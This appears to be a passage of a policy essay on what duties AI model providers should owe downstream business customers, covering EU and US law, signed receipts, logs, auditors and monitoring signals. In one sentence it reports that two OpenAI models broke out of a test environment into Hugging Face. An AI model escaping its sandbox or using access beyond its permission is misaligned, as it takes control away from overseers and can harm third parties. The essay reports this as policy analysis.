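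National authorities supervise most systems that companies build on another company's model, and many of these authorities started late. By March 2026, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

As a downstream provider, the insurer can complain to the AI Office through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the insurer has to explain why it qualifies, give reasons, and supply enough information for the office to assess the alleged breach. Supplying that information could be difficult, since the insurer would be complaining because it lacked information.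 But a credible statistical anomaly might be enough for the office to open an inquiry, and the office could then demand documents that the insurer has no right to see.

The complaint would also have to allege a breach of one of the duties in the Act. Serving a cheaper model than the customer paid for is primarily a breach of contract. It would breach Article 53 only indirectly, for example if the documentation described a model that customers were not receiving.

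The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if the claimant shows it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

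Only individuals can claim under the directive, for harm such as injury, property damage or the loss of personal data. The insurer could not use it to recover an inflated bill. A patient whose health suffered after the insurer wrongly refused treatment might try to sue the insurer under the directive. The insurer would then need evidence about a model it has never been able to inspect, so its contract should require the provider to preserve and supply that evidence if someone sues.

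### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 53. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a provider that advertised one model and secretly served another could face a federal case. But Section 5 does not require companies to make their statements checkable, and the commission would first have to discover the deception.

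Some states have gone further. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on uses, limitations, training data and evaluation. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so deployers should check its current form before relying on it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it gives API customers no right to verify the service they use.

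The federal government also uses its power as a customer. In 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to write AI contracts that restrict vendors' use of government data and let agencies monitor performance over time. A private insurer could ask for similar terms but has less bargaining power.

Banking regulators put most of the responsibility on the customer. Federal guidance from 2011 told banks to validate models they bought from vendors as they would their own. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank was supposed to ask for test results and rely more on its own checks of the model's outputs.

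A tougher federal health rule from 2024 required developers of certified health-records software to show users how a predictive tool had been trained and validated. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement. The rule was never meant to cover an insurer's own claims software.

Hurel and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, has voluntary agreements with leading developers to test their models, and that the government refocused the center on national security in 2025. Its tests may protect the public, but they are not meant to check what a particular customer receives.

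### The missing right to verify

The gap extends beyond the EU and the US. Zhou and colleagues compared their list of security goals with seven groups of frameworks: three sets of industry guidance on AI threats (from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance), NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, and China's rules on generative AI. None requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens were billed.

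Several of the frameworks address supply chains, but they cover malicious components, such as a poisoned model that a developer downloads. They are written on the assumption that the company running the service is honest. As a result, a customer has no right to evidence showing whether it received the model it was promised, even though substituting a different one is a breach of contract.

### Who should carry the duties

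One argument for new duties is that responsibility should follow knowledge. This principle makes more sense applied to each fact than to whole companies, where it gives no clear answer because each side knows things the other doesn't. The insurer knows its policies and can recognise a bad draft, so it would test its drafts. The provider knows when it changed the model, which classifier intervened and how many reasoning tokens it generated, so it would report its changes.

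Putting all the duties on the customer could even make products less safe. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article by one of the researchers involved, describes a game-theory model in which a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its product each choose how much to invest in safety and performance. Suppose that without regulation the developer would contribute 6 units of safety and the other company 4. A regulator then requires the second company to ensure the product reaches 9. The developer can cut its contribution to 3, knowing that the other company must now contribute 6, and the total falls from 10 to 9.

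The numbers are only an illustration, but the researchers found this result for weak rules, meaning rules that require a level no higher than the companies would have reached anyway. When well-calibrated rules applied to both companies, safety and performance sometimes improved and both companies were better off financially. The model does not measure the effect of any existing law, but its results are a reason to be wary of rules like the US banking guidance if nothing comparable applies to the vendor.

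The main argument against new duties is that contracts and competition can protect customers without them. A contract can specify exactly what one customer needs, and companies can revise it faster than a legislature can revise a statute. Dissatisfied customers can also leave. Anthropic abandoned its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 a day after the release because of public criticism, without any order from a regulator.

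That case also shows the weakness of the argument, because customers could object only after Anthropic had disclosed the plan. Competition rewards qualities that buyers can see. If one provider secretly quantized a model and passed on part of the saving, it would look like the better deal, and an honest competitor would lose business for a reason customers could not detect. Small customers also have to accept standard terms, even if a large insurer could negotiate a better contract.

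New duties may lead providers to refuse to serve the customers those duties are meant to protect. Schnurr warns that uncertain or excessive demands could lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk uses such as medicine. As a middle course, the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts about high-risk systems. These would help smaller customers most, since they can't afford to draft and negotiate their own, but a provider could still decline the terms.

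### Notice of changes and hidden safeguards

A duty to give notice would address both drift and safeguards that weaken answers without the customer's knowledge. The provider knows immediately when it has changed something, whereas the insurer's own monitoring may take days to confirm the change. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send information about relevant updates without waiting for a request, because customers can't ask about a change they don't know about.

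The insurer may also need notice of model changes to know which rules apply to it. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system in use before the new rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Suppose the insurer launches its premium calculator in mid-2027 and the provider replaces the underlying model a year later. If that counts as a significant change, the insurer would take on a full set of legal duties, and it might not know that the model had changed.

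The most serious objection is that disclosure weakens safeguards, which was part of Anthropic's case for hiding its Fable 5 restriction. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as exact thresholds and examples of what a classifier misses, but a much weaker reason to hide that a restriction exists. The insurer mainly needs to know which topics the restriction affects, whether it blocks answers or makes them worse, and when it began. Attackers would learn something from these facts too, but they can already discover an open refusal by making a request.

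Urgent security fixes need an exception to any advance notice rule, because notice could tell attackers about a flaw while it is still open. A provider could give notice a few days after such a fix.

Writing notices would take a provider little work, but notices that are too frequent or vague would create more work for customers. If the insurer spent 250 hours grading each retest, 50 minor updates a year would require 12,500 hours. A useful duty would cover only changes that could affect answers and would require the provider to state which part had changed. With those limits, the case for this duty is strong, because the provider can easily supply information that customers would struggle to discover themselves.

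### Verifiable model identity

A legal duty to prove which model answered would target substitution, a problem customers can't solve alone. Zhou and colleagues argue that mechanisms for proving what ran depend on providers' incentives, and a legal duty would change those incentives.

But they also list verifiable serving at production scale as an open problem. A law that required cryptographic proofs today might lock in a method that is far too slow. If the law required hardware attestation instead, customers would still have to trust whoever controls the building that houses the hardware. Most of the evidence of actual substitution also comes from unofficial resellers, the companies least likely to obey such a law.

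A simpler requirement, that the provider attach a signed receipt to every response, would deal with much of the problem at resellers and gateways. The receipt would contain the model's name, the token counts, and hashes of the request the provider received and the answer it returned. The insurer would check the signature with the provider's public key. A reseller that used another model could not produce a valid receipt. If a gateway had added instructions to the prompt, the request's hash would not match the insurer's copy, so an honest gateway would have to disclose its additions. Creating a digital signature takes negligible computing compared with generating an answer.

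A provider could still sign a false receipt. To guard against this, the law could require it to publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights and let an auditor compare the commitment with what the servers have loaded. The servers would go unchecked between audits, but the methods already exist. Regulators could later require proof of individual answers, starting with high-stakes uses, if the cost falls far enough.

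### Logs after an incident

When the assistant produces a harmful draft, the cause may be the insurer's prompt, a gateway, a classifier, a serving fault or the model. The insurer holds only some of the records needed to identify which. EU law will require the provider of a high-risk system to investigate serious incidents, but Schnurr points out that it creates no equivalent duty for suppliers to help. The provider would have to get any such help through the agreement that Article 25(4) requires for high-risk systems only.

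Schnurr proposes that suppliers share relevant logs when a customer suspects a risk, subject to safeguards for trade secrets. A related complaint concerns regulators' access to information. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

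Logs contain the data that customers want providers to delete. A legal duty to keep complete prompts for six months would conflict with the insurer's zero-retention agreement and leave a second copy of patients' records that someone could steal.

The two companies could avoid this by dividing the records. The insurer would keep the text, and the provider would keep a hash of each request and answer, along with the model and configuration identifiers, any action by a classifier, and the token counts. In a dispute, both sides could use the hashes to confirm that they were discussing the same request. At one kilobyte per request, the insurer's million requests a month would add about one gigabyte to the provider's records. Storing that costs almost nothing, but the provider's staff would still need time to search and explain the records. The hidden reasoning would be missing unless the insurer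 had stored its encrypted copy.

Providers also fear receiving many speculative requests. Schnurr notes that the cumulative burden could be significant for a supplier with many customers, and that legitimate requests might be delayed. The duty could therefore begin only when a customer identifies a particular API request and explains what went wrong, and the provider could have a short deadline if someone may have been harmed. This limited duty would modestly extend what the EU already plans for high-risk systems, and it would also help with the claims assistant.

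### Access for accredited auditors

An auditor could answer some questions for thousands of customers at once, including whether the servers load the committed weights and whether bills match the token logs. Suppose it traced 3,000 randomly chosen bills from many customers and found no errors. By the rule of three, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand bills was wrong, provided the logs were genuine. If this cost $500,000 and the provider had 10,000 business customers, the audit would cost $50 per customer. No customer could do the same work for that price, and most would never get permission to do it.

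NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, supported outside access in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) and concluded that the degree of access should depend on the question being studied. Inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, but commenters thought that studying the misuse of advanced models might require much more. One commenter suggested copying the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. NTIA also warned of legal risks to researchers, security risks to companies and privacy risks to people whose data the auditors see. It recommended vetting researchers and limiting their access.

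A common argument for this option is that auditors can make better use of internal access than customers can. The evidence from AuditBench on activations is mixed, but auditors have a clearer advantage with serving logs, configuration files and billing records, which they can interpret with existing methods. Securing the premises of a few auditors is also easier than securing those of every customer.

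Accreditation is harder to organise than access. Ajeya Cotra objects that auditors have no settled standards. Her objection applies to broad judgments, such as whether a model is safe, so official endorsement of those judgments could create false confidence. A first accreditation scheme should cover only model identity, billing, data deletion and notice of changes. The auditor's report should list what the provider refused to show, and someone other than the provider should choose the auditor or at least approve the choice.

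There may also be too few people qualified to do the audits. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AISI assessed 30 models in two years. Routine log checks would need less specialised staff than those assessments, but they would have to be repeated, because an audit provides little evidence about later updates.

The EU already has part of the necessary legal authority. The AI Office has access to general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus also lets it appoint outside auditors and order companies to preserve data and open some AI systems to inspection. Those extra powers apply mainly to systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and to systems built into very large platforms. They would not automatically cover the insurer's assistant, and the office has no duty to report to customers on the service they receive.

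### Live internal signals for every customer

The most demanding proposal would give every customer a continuous feed of log-probabilities, hidden reasoning, probe scores or activations. The insurer has to decide today whether to trust a particular draft. The feed addresses that problem, which the other duties leave unsolved because an audit or an incident log arrives too late.

The proposal also has some basis in the AI Act. Article 13 will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A company that builds such a system on a closed model may struggle to explain an answer if it cannot see the reasoning or the probabilities behind it. On this view, a provider that sells a model for high-stakes decisions should also give its customers what they need to understand those decisions.

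But the drawbacks are much greater than for the other duties. Raw activations alone would be a huge amount of data, and if every customer had a right to the feed, providers would find it hard to exclude rivals and attackers. If 100,000 companies had the right and one in a thousand was a front for a rival or attacker, a hundred fronts would receive the feed. Most honest customers would lack the staff to calibrate a probe score on their own traffic, so they might trust it too much.

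The best arguments for access to a model's internals are usually about access for auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits require it, but this does not imply that a customer such as a health insurer should receive the model's activations. A general duty to give customers this access would therefore create large risks, and few customers could benefit from it.

A narrower rule could make sense for high-risk uses. The provider could test a coarse score on the kind of work vetted customers do, publish its error rates, and then offer it to those customers. The premium calculator might qualify, because the law will require its developer to make its output interpretable.
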